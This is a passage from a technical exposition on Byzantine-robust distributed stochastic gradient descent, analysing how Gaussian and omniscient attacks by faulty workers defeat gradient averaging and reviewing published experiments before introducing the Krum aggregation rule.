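In *Efficient Byzantine-Resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested averaging as a baseline for their own rule. They simulated 20 workers training LeNet, a small image-recognition network, on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in ten classes. Without an attack, their rule reached 84% to 86% accuracy, and they report that it converged just as averaging does. The table gives the accuracy of averaging, in percent, under four attacks.

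| What the Byzantine workers send | 2 of 20 Byzantine | 5 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors with σ = 200 | 9.93 | 9.93 | 9.93 |
| The honest sum, reversed and multiplied by 10¹⁰ | 10.84 | 10.84 | 10.84 |
| Gradients multiplied by 10¹⁰ | 85.87 | 82.47 | 60.67 |
| Gradients computed on wrong labels | 72.71 | 74.93 | 80.11 |

Guessing among ten classes gives about 10% accuracy, so the random and reversed vectors left the model no better than guessing. Two attackers did as much damage as ten. Li and colleagues write that even a single attacker is "devastating" with either method, although the smallest attack for which they give accuracies used two. Their claim is plausible, because one worker sending the reversed sum would still make the average about ten billion times too long. One worker sending random vectors would add noise with a standard deviation of 10 to every entry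 of the average, about 70% as much as two such workers would add.

The other two rows are harder to interpret. If two of 20 workers multiply their gradients by 10¹⁰, each averaged step should be about a billion times too long. A network seems unlikely to reach 86% with such steps, so the attack as run probably differed from its description. Accuracy under wrong labels rose as more workers became Byzantine, when it should have fallen, so differences of several percentage points in that row may be due to chance. The experiment is good evidence that averaging fails under the random and reversed vectors, but poor evidence about milder attacks.

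### Divergence, stalling and a worse model

Papers on Byzantine workers often describe any bad result as a failure to converge, but an attacked average can fail in three different ways.

Training diverges when the parameters keep moving away from any good solution. The counterexample of Xie and colleagues causes this slowly in the delivery example, and a larger reversed vector causes it within a few rounds. The loss rises without limit, so an operator who watches it will notice.

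Training stalls when the parameters stop improving although the true gradient is not zero. Worker 5 can cause this by sending the negative of the sum of the honest workers' gradients, which makes the average zero. The guess then stays at 40 and the loss at 82 for as long as the attack lasts. An operator might blame the stall on a badly chosen learning rate.

Training can also converge to a worse model. If worker 5 sends −60 in every round, the guess settles around 45 minutes, where the honest gradients add up to about 60 and cancel the false one. Worker 5 can do this without knowing anything about the other workers. The loss levels off at about 144.5 instead of 32, and the curve looks like that of a finished run. To find the error, the firm would have to know what loss to expect or check its quotes against real deliveries.

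An attack can produce a worse model even when a convergence proof holds. The theorem that Xie and colleagues adopt from Blanchard and colleagues guarantees that the true gradient approaches zero. In the delivery example, the gradient is zero only at 30 minutes, so the theorem would rule out all three failures. But the loss of a neural network has many points where the gradient is zero, some much worse than others, and the theorem still holds if an attacker steers training towards a bad one.

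Accuracy alone may not show which failure occurred. In Li and colleagues' experiment, an accuracy near 10% could come from a network whose parameters grew without limit or from one that never learned anything. The loss or the size of the parameters over time would show the difference.

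## The Gaussian attack: random vectors of large variance

A Byzantine worker can fill the average with noise without knowing anything about the honest gradients. In the Gaussian attack, each of the f Byzantine workers sends d new random numbers in every round, drawn independently from the same normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The noise therefore has an isotropic covariance, meaning it is equally strong in every direction. Xie and colleagues were calling this the Gaussian attack by early 2018.

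### The effect on one average

The honest vectors have mean g and the false ones have mean zero, so the expected average is

((n − f)/n) · g.

With 20 workers, six of them Byzantine, this expected value is 0.7g. On average, the server's step is in the right direction but 30% too short, as it would be if the six workers had sent zero vectors.

The harm comes from the spread. The variances of independent random numbers add up, so the sum of f false numbers has variance fσ². Dividing by n gives the noise that the attack adds to each parameter's average, which has standard deviation

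σ√f/n.

For σ = 200, this standard deviation is 24.5. The honest workers' noise adds s√(n − f)/n, which is only 0.19 if s is 1. At a learning rate of 0.1, every step moves every parameter by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2.45.

Over all d parameters, the added noise has a typical length of σ√(f·d)/n. In a model with a million parameters that is about 24,500, while a true gradient g of length 10 contributes only 7. A short step reduces the loss only if the inner product of the average and g is positive. Here the inner product has a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 245, so it is negative in about 39% of rounds. When the gradient has shrunk to length 1, this rises to about 49%. Even the steps with a positive inner product are usually far too long to reduce the loss.

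Under this attack, averaging meets Blanchard and colleagues' requirement for a resilient rule's expected direction, because 0.7g points along g, but it fails their requirement on size, because the attacker can make σ arbitrarily large.

The attackers could do more harm with the same σ by coordinating. Their independent random vectors partly cancel, so the noise grows only with the square root of f. If all six sent the same random vector, the noise per parameter would be σf/n, or 60 instead of 24.5. The lack of coordination also helps some weak defences. Xie and colleagues tested the medoid, which picks the received vector with the smallest total distance to the others and has no guarantee against Byzantine workers. It still worked, which they attributed to the weakness of the attack.

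### Accumulation over many rounds

Errors with mean zero also partly cancel over time. If nothing pulled the parameters back, each would follow a random walk, and its standard deviation after t rounds would be γσ√(f·t)/n. With the numbers above, that is 24.5 after 100 rounds and about 55 after 500. A constant push of 2.45 per round in one direction, which is closer to how the omniscient attack works, would move a parameter by 1,225 in 500 rounds.

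The honest gradients still pull the guess toward the minimum. Suppose worker 5 in the delivery example sends random numbers with σ = 200. The average is then 0.8(x − 30) plus noise with a standard deviation of 40. With γ = 0.5, each round reduces the guess's distance from 30 by 40% and adds a random error of about 20 minutes. In the first round, the expected loss rises from 82 to about 250.

Eventually the two effects balance. The guess then varies around 30 minutes with a standard deviation D that satisfies D² = (0.6D)² + 20², so D is 25 minutes. The average loss is about 345, far worse than before training, and the firm quotes a negative delivery time in about 12% of rounds.

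This balance is called the noise floor. Let h be the curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameter moves, which is 1 in the delivery example. For small γ, the attack leaves each parameter fluctuating around its best value with a standard deviation of about

σ · √(γf / (2n(n − f)h)).

With 20 workers, six of them Byzantine, σ = 200, γ = 0.1 and h = 1, the floor is about 7. Without any pull, the walk would have reached 55 after 500 rounds. Neural networks usually have many parameters that affect the loss only weakly. For these, h is close to zero, so they wander almost freely.

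### How large σ must be

If σ equals the honest noise s, the false numbers vary as much as honest ones, so the average is no noisier than without an attack, and the only effect is the shorter step. The table shows the delivery example with s = 2, γ = 0.5 and one Gaussian worker out of five. Without an attack, the average loss is 32.1.

| σ | Noise in the average | Standard deviation of the guess (minutes) | Average loss |
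|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 32.1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 32.2 |
| 20 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 35.3 |
| 200 | 40 | 25 | 345 |
| 2,000 | 400 | 250 | 31,282 |

Once σ is well above s, multiplying σ by 10 multiplies the extra loss by about 100, so an attacker that knows nothing about s can choose a huge σ. But a huge σ also makes the attacker's vectors easy to spot. At σ = 200, they are typically about 100 times further from the true gradient than honest vectors, so almost any rule that discounts distant vectors can deal with them.

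### Whether averaging can still converge

Blanchard and colleagues write that averaging "does not converge" when a third of the workers are Gaussian. This is a fair description of their experiment but too strong as a general claim about a fixed σ.

*Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* sets out the standard theory for losses with a single valley. With a fixed learning rate, the expected loss quickly gets near its minimum, and then noise prevents further progress. A smaller learning rate slows training but brings the expected loss closer to the minimum. One schedule therefore halves the learning rate each time the expected loss nears the level where progress would stop. The theory doesn't require the noise to come from honest sampling, so it still applies under a Gaussian attack with a fixed σ, which gives the server a shortened gradient plus noise of finite variance.

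For gradient descent to converge fully, the learning rate must shrink at a suitable speed. The sum of the learning rates must be infinite, so that the parameters can travel any distance, and the sum of the squared rates must be finite, to limit the total noise. A learning rate proportional to 1/t in round t meets both conditions. Blanchard and colleagues assume them in their convergence proof for Krum, the rule they designed.

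Suppose the delivery firm uses γ = 1.25/t against one Gaussian worker with σ = 200. After T rounds, the guess has a standard deviation of 50/√T minutes. The guess converges to 30, but getting within half a minute takes about 10,000 rounds. Five honest workers with γ = 1/t would need about three rounds.

The attacker can easily counter this by increasing σ as the learning rate falls. If worker 5 uses σ = 200t in round t, the random part of each step stays at 50 minutes while the pull towards 30 fades. The standard deviation reaches about 290 minutes after 100 rounds and 2,900 after 10,000. The threat model allows this, and the attacker doesn't need to know the exact schedule, because it can raise σ faster than any plausible learning rate falls. So although averaging can survive any fixed σ, it has no guarantee against workers that send random vectors of their own choosing.

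*Phocas* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) proves a bound that covers a fixed learning rate and more general losses, including those of neural networks. If the expected squared distance between a rule's output and g is at most Δ, the squared length of the gradient, averaged over the rounds, eventually falls to Δ or below. For averaging with six Gaussian workers out of 20 and σ = 200, Δ is at least 600 per parameter, or 600 million for a model with a million parameters, which makes the bound too loose to be useful. The bound also does not improve as γ shrinks, because it has to cover errors that push the same way in every round. The standard theory gives a better result for Gaussian errors because they do not push the same way in every round.

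A small learning rate helps only when it multiplies the noise, which it does not do when machines exchange whole models instead of gradients. Sinha, Farajzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *FedSharp*, studied 100 devices in a ring with no server, where each device receives models from others over noisy links. The noise goes straight into the parameters, and a smaller learning rate only weakens the training that would correct it. They estimate that the variance in the parameters settles at about v/(2qγh), where v is the variance of the noise on one link, q is the number of models that a device averages, and γ is the learning rate, so the floor rises as γ falls. In their tests, the noise on each link had a standard deviation of 0.01, and γ fell to about 0.0019 by round 500. With h = 1, a device that used only one received model would settle at a standard deviation of about 0.16, sixteen times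 that of the noise on a single link.

The same tests included 33 Byzantine devices that sent random models with σ = 1. Basil, an earlier method that keeps only the received model with the lowest loss, rejected all the false models. Its accuracy still declined after an initial rise, but much the same happened without Byzantine devices, so Sinha and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the links. Such experiments need a control run without Byzantine devices, because ordinary noise can reduce accuracy in the same way as a Gaussian attack.

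### The 2017 experiment

The first test of the Gaussian attack used spambase, a public set of emails labelled as spam or legitimate. Blanchard and colleagues trained a neural network with two hidden layers on it, using 20 workers and mini-batches of three emails. They measured the error by cross-validation, testing the model on emails kept out of its training. In the attacked runs, 33% of the workers (six or seven of the 20) were Gaussian.

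Without an attack, training was faster with averaging than with Krum, which uses only one worker's vector in each round. With the Gaussian workers present, training with averaging made no progress, while Krum performed as it did without an attack. Blanchard and colleagues call the Gaussian behaviour "rather mild".

A further comparison included a hybrid rule that averages with probability 1/t in round t and uses Krum otherwise. The rule always averages in the first round and can be expected to do so in about seven of 500 rounds. The attackers' noise passes through unfiltered in those rounds, yet the hybrid was about as robust as Krum. This fits the random-walk account above. Honest gradients can correct a few large random errors, especially if most of them come early, but not one in every round.

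The size of the attack is uncertain because the patent application covering the experiments gives 200 as the standard deviation in one place and as the variance in another. If 200 is the variance, σ is only 14.1. The table shows the difference, and its first three rows use six Gaussian workers out of 20.

| | Standard deviation of 200 | Variance of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| σ | 200 | 14.1 |
| Noise in the average, per parameter | 24.5 | 1.7 |
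| Random walk after 500 rounds at γ = 0.1 | 55 | 3.9 |
| Average loss in the delivery example | 345 | 33.7 |

Under the second reading, the attack would be almost harmless to the delivery firm. It would probably still ruin a neural network, because the weights are usually well below 1 and a random change of 3.9 in each would overwhelm what the network had learned.

Later experiments support the finding but don't settle which reading is right. In *Phocas*, Xie and colleagues specify a standard deviation of 200, with six false vectors out of 20. They trained a network for 500 rounds to recognise handwritten digits, with γ = 0.1 as in the calculations above, and averaged the results of ten runs. Plain averaging failed, and the robust rules differed very little in their results.

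They report similar results for a convolutional network, a type designed for images, on CIFAR-10 photographs. The learning rate was 0.0005, so the random step was about 0.012 per parameter and the walk would reach only about 0.8 after 4,000 rounds. If that distance was enough to defeat averaging, the 3.9 that follows from a variance of 200 may well have been enough in 2017. The networks and tasks differ, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

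### Other variances and other means

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Tolerating Adversarial Attacks and Byzantine Faults in Distributed Machine Learning*, varied both the standard deviation (0.1, 1 or 200) and the mean (0 or −10⁸) of the random vectors. Like the patent application, they call the standard deviation of 200 a variance in one place. They simulated 50 workers training a convolutional network on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, with a learning rate of 0.05 and 200 rounds.

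The random vectors have a mean of zero, and the three values of σ produce very different attacks. The table gives the noise for 24 Byzantine workers, the largest number tested.

| σ | Noise in the average, per parameter | Random walk after 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 200 | 20 | 14 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that averaging cannot tolerate even one Byzantine worker. That is believable for σ = 200, but not for σ = 0.1. At σ = 0.1, a single worker would add noise of 0.002 to each parameter's average, and the resulting random walk would reach about 0.001 in 200 rounds. Even 24 such workers would probably do no worse than shorten the average step by about half.

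They also report that their rule, which averages the vectors nearest to the median, remained accurate with 24 Byzantine workers. They found that Krum did best when the false vectors were far from the honest ones and was more vulnerable when the two were similar. A small σ may therefore be a harder test for a rule that selects vectors, though it is an easier one for averaging.

A mean of −10⁸ changes the nature of the attack. If the random vectors have mean μ in every coordinate, the expected average is

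((n − f)/n) · g + (f/n) · μ.

The second term is the same in every round, so it does not cancel over time. With 24 Byzantine workers it is −48 million, and at γ = 0.05 each round increases every parameter by 2.4 million. A standard deviation of 200 is negligible at that scale, so the Byzantine workers are in effect all sending the same vector every round. The attack is therefore directed, although its direction has no connection with the gradient.

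Shrinking the learning rate does not help against a non-zero mean. If worker 5 in the delivery example sends random numbers with a mean of −60, a suitable schedule removes the noise, but the guess still converges to 45 minutes instead of 30, as it would if the worker sent exactly −60 every time. Results for a mean of −10⁸ are therefore weak evidence of how well a rule handles large variance.

Other authors move the mean towards the honest vectors. In *Decentralized online stochastic generalized Nash Equilibrium seeking for multi-cluster games* (2025), the Byzantine participants draw their messages from a normal distribution centred on a weighted average of their honest neighbours' messages. The attack then no longer shortens the step and only adds noise. The Byzantine participants must also know those messages, so the attack is no longer blind.

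### The attack in recent papers

The Gaussian attack is still standard in test suites. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Learning Revisited* (2026) calls it the "random attack", and *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (2026) tests it alongside sign-flipping and several subtler attacks. Few recent authors use a standard deviation of 200. Gaucher and colleagues use a variance of 1. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression*, write the distribution as N(0, 10), which by the usual convention means a variance of 10. Al-Masri (2026), in *FedTether*, says only that the noise is large.

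| Paper | Variance | σ | What the workers send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaucher and colleagues | 1 | 1 | Gradients |
| Sinha and colleagues | 1 | 1 | Whole models |
| Wang and colleagues | 10 | 3.2 | Gradients |
| Al-Masri | "Large" | "Large" | Changes to the model after local training |

A variance of 1 is 40,000 times smaller than that of the attack in *Phocas*, but σ alone does not determine an attack's strength, because the random part of each step depends on γσ. With the same workers, this part is as large for σ = 1 at a learning rate of 0.1 as for σ = 200 at 0.0005, the setting of the CIFAR-10 test in *Phocas*. The honest gradients' contribution to each step is 200 times larger at the learning rate of 0.1, so training has a much better chance of recovering.

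The effect of the noise depends just as much on what the workers send. The server multiplies a gradient by the learning rate before applying it to the parameters, but it doesn't scale a whole model this way. Noise with σ = 1 may be modest in a gradient, but it wipes out nearly everything in a model whose weights are mostly below 1. Al-Masri's workers send changes, which the server also averages and applies without scaling them down.

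In Al-Masri's experiment, three of ten workers sent Gaussian noise while the group trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10. With plain averaging, the classifier's final accuracy was 9.4%, no better than guessing, and it never rose above that level during training. When the three workers sent their own updates with the sign reversed, accuracy reached 55.1%. A random attack with large enough vectors can thus do more damage than a correctly aimed attack with vectors of ordinary size.

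The attack is much less useful for comparing defences. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) tests seven robust rules on handwritten digits, with five Byzantine workers out of 20. Under the Gaussian attack, all seven score between 94.3% and 96.7%. Under a bit-flipping attack, they range from 9.8% to 95.8%. A good score under the Gaussian attack shows that a rule is better than averaging, but it would not have distinguished the best of these rules from one that bit-flipping reduces to guessing.

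## The omniscient attack: a good gradient estimate, reversed and enlarged

The random vectors of a Gaussian attack push the parameters uphill in some rounds and downhill in others, so much of the damage cancels out. In the omniscient attack, every false vector is −κg, where g is an accurate estimate of the gradient and κ is greater than 1, so it always pushes uphill. If κ is large enough, the average of all the vectors also points opposite to the gradient, and the server's normal update raises the loss.

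### The 2017 and 2018 versions

In the 2017 version, g comes from the whole training set. Blanchard and colleagues give no value for κ. They say only that the reversed vector is "scaled to a large length" and, elsewhere, that the factor is arbitrarily large. The Byzantine workers all use the same data, so they send the same vector if they use the same κ.

Xie and colleagues set a specific size for the attack in 2018. Each of their Byzantine workers sends the sum of the round's honest vectors multiplied by −10²⁰. With six Byzantine workers out of 20, the 14 honest vectors add up to about 14g, so κ is about 1.4 × 10²¹ and the average is about −4 × 10²⁰ · g. On a loss of x²/2, where the gradient equals x, with their learning rate of 0.1, a parameter that starts at 1 would reach about 4 × 10¹⁹ in the first round and exceed the largest 32-bit floating-point number in the second.

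The 2017 vector points opposite to the true gradient, while the 2018 vector points opposite to the honest workers' mean, which differs slightly because it includes that round's noise. Both vectors are so large that this difference hardly affects an average, and plain averaging failed in both tests.

### The reversal threshold

The n − f honest vectors add up to about (n − f)g, and the f false ones add −κfg. Dividing the total by n gives the expected average:

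((n − f) − κf)/n · g.

Each attacker therefore cancels κ honest workers. The average keeps the direction of g while honest workers remain uncancelled, and it reverses when κ exceeds

(n − f)/f.

The table gives this threshold for 20 workers, with the expected average for two values of κ.

| Byzantine workers | Threshold for κ | Average at κ = 1 | Average at κ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 0.9g | 0.45g |
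| 2 | 9 | 0.8g | −0.1g |
| 4 | 4 | 0.6g | −1.2g |
| 6 | 2.33 | 0.4g | −2.3g |
| 9 | 1.22 | 0.1g | −3.95g |

In the delivery example, one of the five workers is Byzantine, so the threshold is 4. Suppose workers 1 to 4 again send 12.5, 9.0, 10.8 and 7.9, while worker 5 knows the true gradient is 10. The current guess is 40 minutes, the loss is 82 and the learning rate is 0.5.

| κ | Worker 5 sends | Average | New guess | New loss |
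|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | 6.04 | 36.98 | 56.4 |
| 4 | −40 | 0.04 | 39.98 | 81.8 |
| 10 | −100 | −11.96 | 45.98 | 159.7 |
| 100 | −1,000 | −191.96 | 135.98 | 5,648 |

At κ = 4, training stalls. The expected average is zero whatever the guess is, so the updates don't tend to move it towards 30. The honest workers' noise still moves the guess randomly by about 0.4 minutes per round, or about 4 minutes over 100 rounds.

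### A plain sign flip

A worker that sends its own gradient with the sign reversed is using κ = 1. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* defines the sign-flipping attack this way. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) notes that the attacker doesn't need to know the other participants' updates.

With κ = 1, the expected average is (n − 2f)/n · g. This has the same direction as g whenever fewer than half the workers are Byzantine, so a minority can slow averaging but not reverse it. This fits Al-Masri's test, in which averaging still made progress with three sign-flipping workers out of ten, which should leave 40% of the step.

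The server could offset even a severe slowdown by multiplying its learning rate by n/(n − 2f), but this would also enlarge the noise. After this correction, the average is only as accurate as that of (n − 2f)²/n honest workers. With 20 workers, that is 16.2 honest workers for one sign-flipper, 3.2 for six and 0.2 for nine, so nine sign-flippers leave the server worse off than if it had trained with a single honest worker.

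A sign flip can also become much stronger if workers take several local training steps before reporting, as they often do in federated learning. According to *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, the attacker flips the sign at every local step. Suppose each worker takes 30 steps on the loss x²/2 with a learning rate of 0.1. An honest worker reduces x by about 96%, while a sign-flipping worker multiplies it by about 17. The attacker therefore reports a change about 17 times as large as an honest one, with the opposite sign, so in effect κ is about 17. Two such workers out of 20 are enough to reverse the average.

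### Steady drift and random walk

Above the threshold, the errors compound. Take the loss x²/2 again, with γ = 0.1 and one Byzantine worker out of 20. Suppose κ is 39, about twice the threshold, and ignore the honest workers' noise. The average is (19x − 39x)/20 = −x, so the update is

x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.1 · x(t) = 1.1 · x(t).

The parameter x grows by 10% per round, so after 50 rounds it is about 117 times its starting value. The loss, which depends on the square of x, is nearly 14,000 times higher. With 20 honest workers, x would have shrunk to about 0.5% of its starting value.

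The growth depends on the false number being proportional to the gradient. The table compares four ways the twentieth worker could behave when x starts at 1. In the three attacks, the worker sends numbers of similar size in the first round.

| What the worker sends | x after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| The correct gradient, x | 0.005 |
| Random numbers with σ = 39 | Close to 0, with a standard deviation of 0.46 |
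| −39 in every round | 2.05 |
| −39x | 117 |

The honest gradients grow as x moves away from zero, which limits the damage from the random numbers and from the constant −39. The omniscient worker's number grows in proportion to the honest gradients and always outweighs them. By round 50 the worker is sending about −4,200, and there is no noise floor or new balance point at which x could settle.

A neural network may not diverge so regularly. Its loss may flatten out far from any good solution, and where the true gradient is close to zero, −κg is also small. The attack could then leave the network's parameters stuck there instead of sending them to infinity.

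Shrinking the learning rate does not restore descent, because x grows by a factor of 1 + γ each round for any positive γ. At γ = 0.01, x takes 479 rounds to grow 117-fold, instead of 50. A learning rate of 1/t in round t would average out the noise of a Gaussian attack with a fixed σ, but here x still reaches 51 times its starting value after 50 rounds and 501 times after 500. A rate of 1/t² limits the growth to about 3.7 times the starting value, but only because the parameters soon stop moving. It would also keep them from moving far in honest training.

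Larger mini-batches make the honest vectors more accurate, but the expected average still points the wrong way. Adding honest workers raises the threshold, but the attacker can respond by raising κ.

### What a poor estimate costs the attacker

An attacker without the whole training set can use an unbiased estimate of g without changing the expected average or the reversal threshold. The estimation error only adds noise, which κ enlarges along with the gradient.

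Suppose the attacker in the example above estimates each gradient with a standard error of 0.5, half the size of the true gradient at the start. After 50 rounds, x is still 117 on average, with a standard deviation of 25. Early errors affect x most because later rounds multiply them.

In a large model, most of the false vector may be error. With a million parameters, honest noise of s = 1 and a true gradient of length 10, an attacker that uses one ordinary mini-batch sends a reversed gradient of length 10κ plus an error of typical length 1,000κ. This vector resembles a Gaussian attack with σ = κ, but it has a consistent uphill component. Its inner product with g has a mean of −100κ and a standard deviation of 10κ, so it is almost always negative. The standard deviation is this small because the error is spread over a million directions and only its component along g affects the inner product.

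As in the delivery example, errors matter more near the end of training. When the true gradient has shrunk to length 1, a single attacker's vector points uphill in only about 84% of rounds. Six attackers using separate mini-batches can together raise this to about 99%, because their errors partly cancel. Each attacker could also use its whole share of the data instead of a mini-batch. In the 2017 experiment on spambase, a twentieth of the 4,601 emails would have been about 230, and a gradient estimated from that many emails would have about a ninth of the noise of one estimated from a mini-batch of three.

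Even a bias in the estimate may only delay the damage. If the attacker's estimate is always 1 too low in the one-parameter example, x falls from 1 to its best value, zero, in about seven rounds, then keeps falling and is near −110 after 50. An attacker with unrepresentative data can therefore help training for a while before ruining it.

### The 2017 experiments

Blanchard and colleagues used the omniscient attack to measure how much using Krum reduces accuracy. Krum's updates are noisier than averages because each uses only one worker's vector, but larger mini-batches reduce the noise. They therefore varied the batch size and recorded the error at round 500, both with no Byzantine workers and with 45% of workers carrying out the omniscient attack. They trained the same type of network as in the Gaussian experiment to filter spam on spambase and to recognize handwritten digits on MNIST, a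 public set of 60,000 training images.

Averaging had the lowest error when there was no attack and failed whenever there was an attack. Krum improved as the mini-batches grew. With 20 examples in each mini-batch, Krum under attack was as accurate as averaging without an attack.

Blanchard and colleagues repeated the comparison on MNIST with a convolutional network of four layers followed by a fully connected one. For the runs over time, they used Multi-Krum, a variant that averages several of the vectors Krum ranks best. At three batch sizes, Multi-Krum with 45% omniscient workers performed about as well as averaging with no attackers. The convolutional network needed only a fairly small batch to match unattacked averaging after 500 rounds.

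These results confirm that averaging fails under a very strong attack, but they do not test the threshold closely. If there were 20 workers, as in the Gaussian experiment, 45% means nine attackers and a threshold of 1.22, which is far below any large κ. Runs with κ just below and just above 1.22 would have shown whether the formula holds for a neural network. The share of attackers is also slightly higher than Krum's proof covers, since the proof requires n to be greater than 2f + 2, which allows at most eight attackers out of 20 workers.

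Reviewers raised two further doubts in the reviews that the conference published alongside the paper (NIPS, 2017). One objected that round 500 is early in training. The reviewer calculated that even with mini-batches of 100, 500 rounds use 50,000 examples, less than one pass through MNIST. That is correct for Krum, which uses one worker's batch per round. Averaging over 20 workers would use a million examples, or about 17 passes. At the batch size of 20 where Krum caught up, its updates would have used only 10,000 examples. The finding that Krum performs almost as well as averaging therefore applies to early training. Krum's extra noise is likely to matter more later, when the gradients are small, and the reviewer asked for results closer to convergence.

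An attacker that can choose κ can reverse the average by controlling one worker in 20, with any κ above 19, or one in a thousand, with any κ above 999. Another reviewer called a failure rate of one third extremely high and expected averaging to remain very competitive at realistic rates. That expectation is plausible for accidental faults of ordinary size, but wrong for this attacker.

### An omniscient attack with κ = 5

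The name now also covers much weaker attacks. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues tested robust rules for softmax regression, a simple model that assigns a probability to each of several classes. In their omniscient attack, a Byzantine machine computes the gradient on its own data and sends it multiplied by −5. They describe this as modelling an adversary that knows the gradient, but the machine needs no information from the other machines. They ran the attack with 10% and 20% of the machines Byzantine.

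Those two settings are on opposite sides of the reversal threshold. With 10% Byzantine machines, the threshold is 9, and the average would be 0.9g − 0.5g = 0.4g, so plain averaging would take shorter steps in the same direction. With 20%, the threshold is 4, and the average would be 0.8g − g = −0.2g, which points in the opposite direction.

In each round of the algorithm, one machine adds a correction based on the combined gradient to its own loss function, then minimises the result. For a simple bowl-shaped loss, and ignoring the penalty that keeps most parameters at zero, this would reach the best solution in one round if the combined gradient were correct. With 0.4g, each round would leave 60% of the remaining distance to that solution, so training would still be nearly complete after ten rounds. With −0.2g, the distance would grow by 20% per round and be about six times its original size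 after ten.

Their experiments on artificial data do not test this prediction because they leave out plain averaging. They plot the coordinate-wise median, a trimmed mean (which drops the largest and smallest values for each parameter) and a model trained on all the data in one place. Both robust rules reduced the error quickly before it levelled off. Even plain averaging should have made progress at the 10% setting, so a rule's success there is weak evidence that it is robust.

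The same paper describes what Wang and colleagues call a bit-flip attack, which multiplies the first ten coordinates of a machine's gradient by −10 and is stronger than the omniscient attack on those coordinates. The threshold formula applies to each coordinate separately. With 10% Byzantine machines, the average of those ten coordinates would be −0.1 times the true value, so the bit-flip attack would reverse them, while the omniscient attack would reverse none.

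Plain averaging does appear in a test on 67,557 positions from the board game Connect-4, which the model sorts into three classes. With ten machines, two of them Byzantine, averaging reduced accuracy from 66.8% at the start to 26.8%, while both robust rules raised it to about 75%. A reversed average would cause this kind of decline, but Wang and colleagues do not name the attack they used, and strong random noise could have had a similar effect.

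### Other names and strengths

Papers use "omniscient" to describe an attacker's knowledge as well as to name a particular vector. *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote* (2025) defines omniscient adversaries as workers that know the true gradient at each step. Workers in its system send only the sign of each gradient entry, so an omniscient adversary cannot enlarge the gradient.

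*ByGARS* (2020) separates omniscient attacks, which use information about other workers, from local attacks, which do not. It classifies an attack that multiplies the honest workers' mean by a negative number as omniscient, and one that multiplies the worker's own gradient by a negative number as local. The attack of Wang and colleagues is local under this classification.

The label "sign-flipping" is also unreliable. *RSA* (2018) uses it for a worker that sends −4 times its correct value, and reports that ordinary stochastic gradient descent failed with four attackers and with eight. *Zeno++* (2019) uses it for an attack in which four or eight of the ten workers send −10 times the gradient. Both attacks enlarge the value as well as reversing its sign, so neither result shows that a plain sign flip (κ = 1) defeats averaging.

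Papers also measure attack strength from different zero points. *Fall of Empires* writes the false vector as −ε times the honest workers' mean, so ε is the same as κ. It treats the 2017 attack as the case of large ε and shows that small values can defeat some defences that stop large ones. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) includes an attack based on that work but writes the false vector as (1 − ζ) times an estimate of the gradient, so κ = ζ − 1. Setting ε to 1 in *Fall of Empires* therefore gives a full sign flip, while setting ζ to 1 in the 2022 paper gives a vector of zeros.

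*FedSECA* (2024) uses another name, "scaling", for multiplying a gradient by 10. It notes that reversing the direction as well turns this into the attack that *Fall of Empires* calls inner-product manipulation. If two workers out of 20 multiply their gradients by 10, the average is 1.9g and the step is nearly twice as long, whereas multiplying by −10 makes the average −0.1g, a small step in the opposite direction.

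The threshold formula lets us compare attacks that have different names. *Zeno++* studies a server that applies each gradient as it arrives, so for that paper the table gives the mean over ten workers.

| Source | Name of the attack | κ | Byzantine share | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanchard and colleagues | Omniscient | "Large" | 45% | Reversed and very long |
| Xie and colleagues | Omniscient | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 30% | −4 × 10²⁰ · g |
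| Wang and colleagues | Omniscient | 5 | 10% | 0.4g |
| Wang and colleagues | Omniscient | 5 | 20% | −0.2g |
| *Zeno++* | Sign-flipping | 10 | 40% | −3.4g |
| *Zeno++* | Sign-flipping | 10 | 80% | −7.8g |

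## Aggregation rules that use distances and medians

Averaging fails against both attacks because each received vector moves the result in proportion to its length. Other aggregation rules limit the influence of distant vectors, either by measuring the distances between vectors or by ranking the values sent for each parameter. Most of these rules withstand the Gaussian attack, but the omniscient attack defeats several of them, including the median, which is a standard way to handle outliers.

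### Byzantine resilience

Blanchard and colleagues began by defining what a replacement for averaging has to achieve. Write F for the rule's output and E[F] for its expected value over the honest workers' random samples. The rule is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient, for some angle α below 90 degrees, if it meets a condition on direction and a condition on length whatever the f Byzantine workers send. The condition on direction is

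⟨E[F], g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) · ‖g‖² > 0.

The condition on length requires the averages of ‖F‖², ‖F‖³ and ‖F‖⁴ to each stay below a fixed combination of similar averages for the honest vectors, which the attackers cannot change.

The condition on direction holds if E[F] lies within some distance D of g, where D is less than ‖g‖, and then sin α = D/‖g‖. In the delivery example, suppose g is 10 and a rule's expected output is always within 5 of it. Then sin α is 0.5, α is 30 degrees, and the expected output is at least 5. The rule's output may still be wrong in individual rounds, because the condition covers only the expected output.

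### Krum, step by step

Blanchard and colleagues rejected two simpler rules before choosing Krum. One picks the vector closest to all the others, but two colluding workers can defeat it. The other examines every group of n − f vectors and keeps the most compact group. This resists collusion, but the number of groups grows very quickly. There are 38,760 groups with 20 workers and six attackers, and about 3 × 10²⁵ with 100 workers and 30 attackers.

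Krum also looks for a compact group, but only around each received vector:

1. The server computes the squared distance between every pair of vectors.
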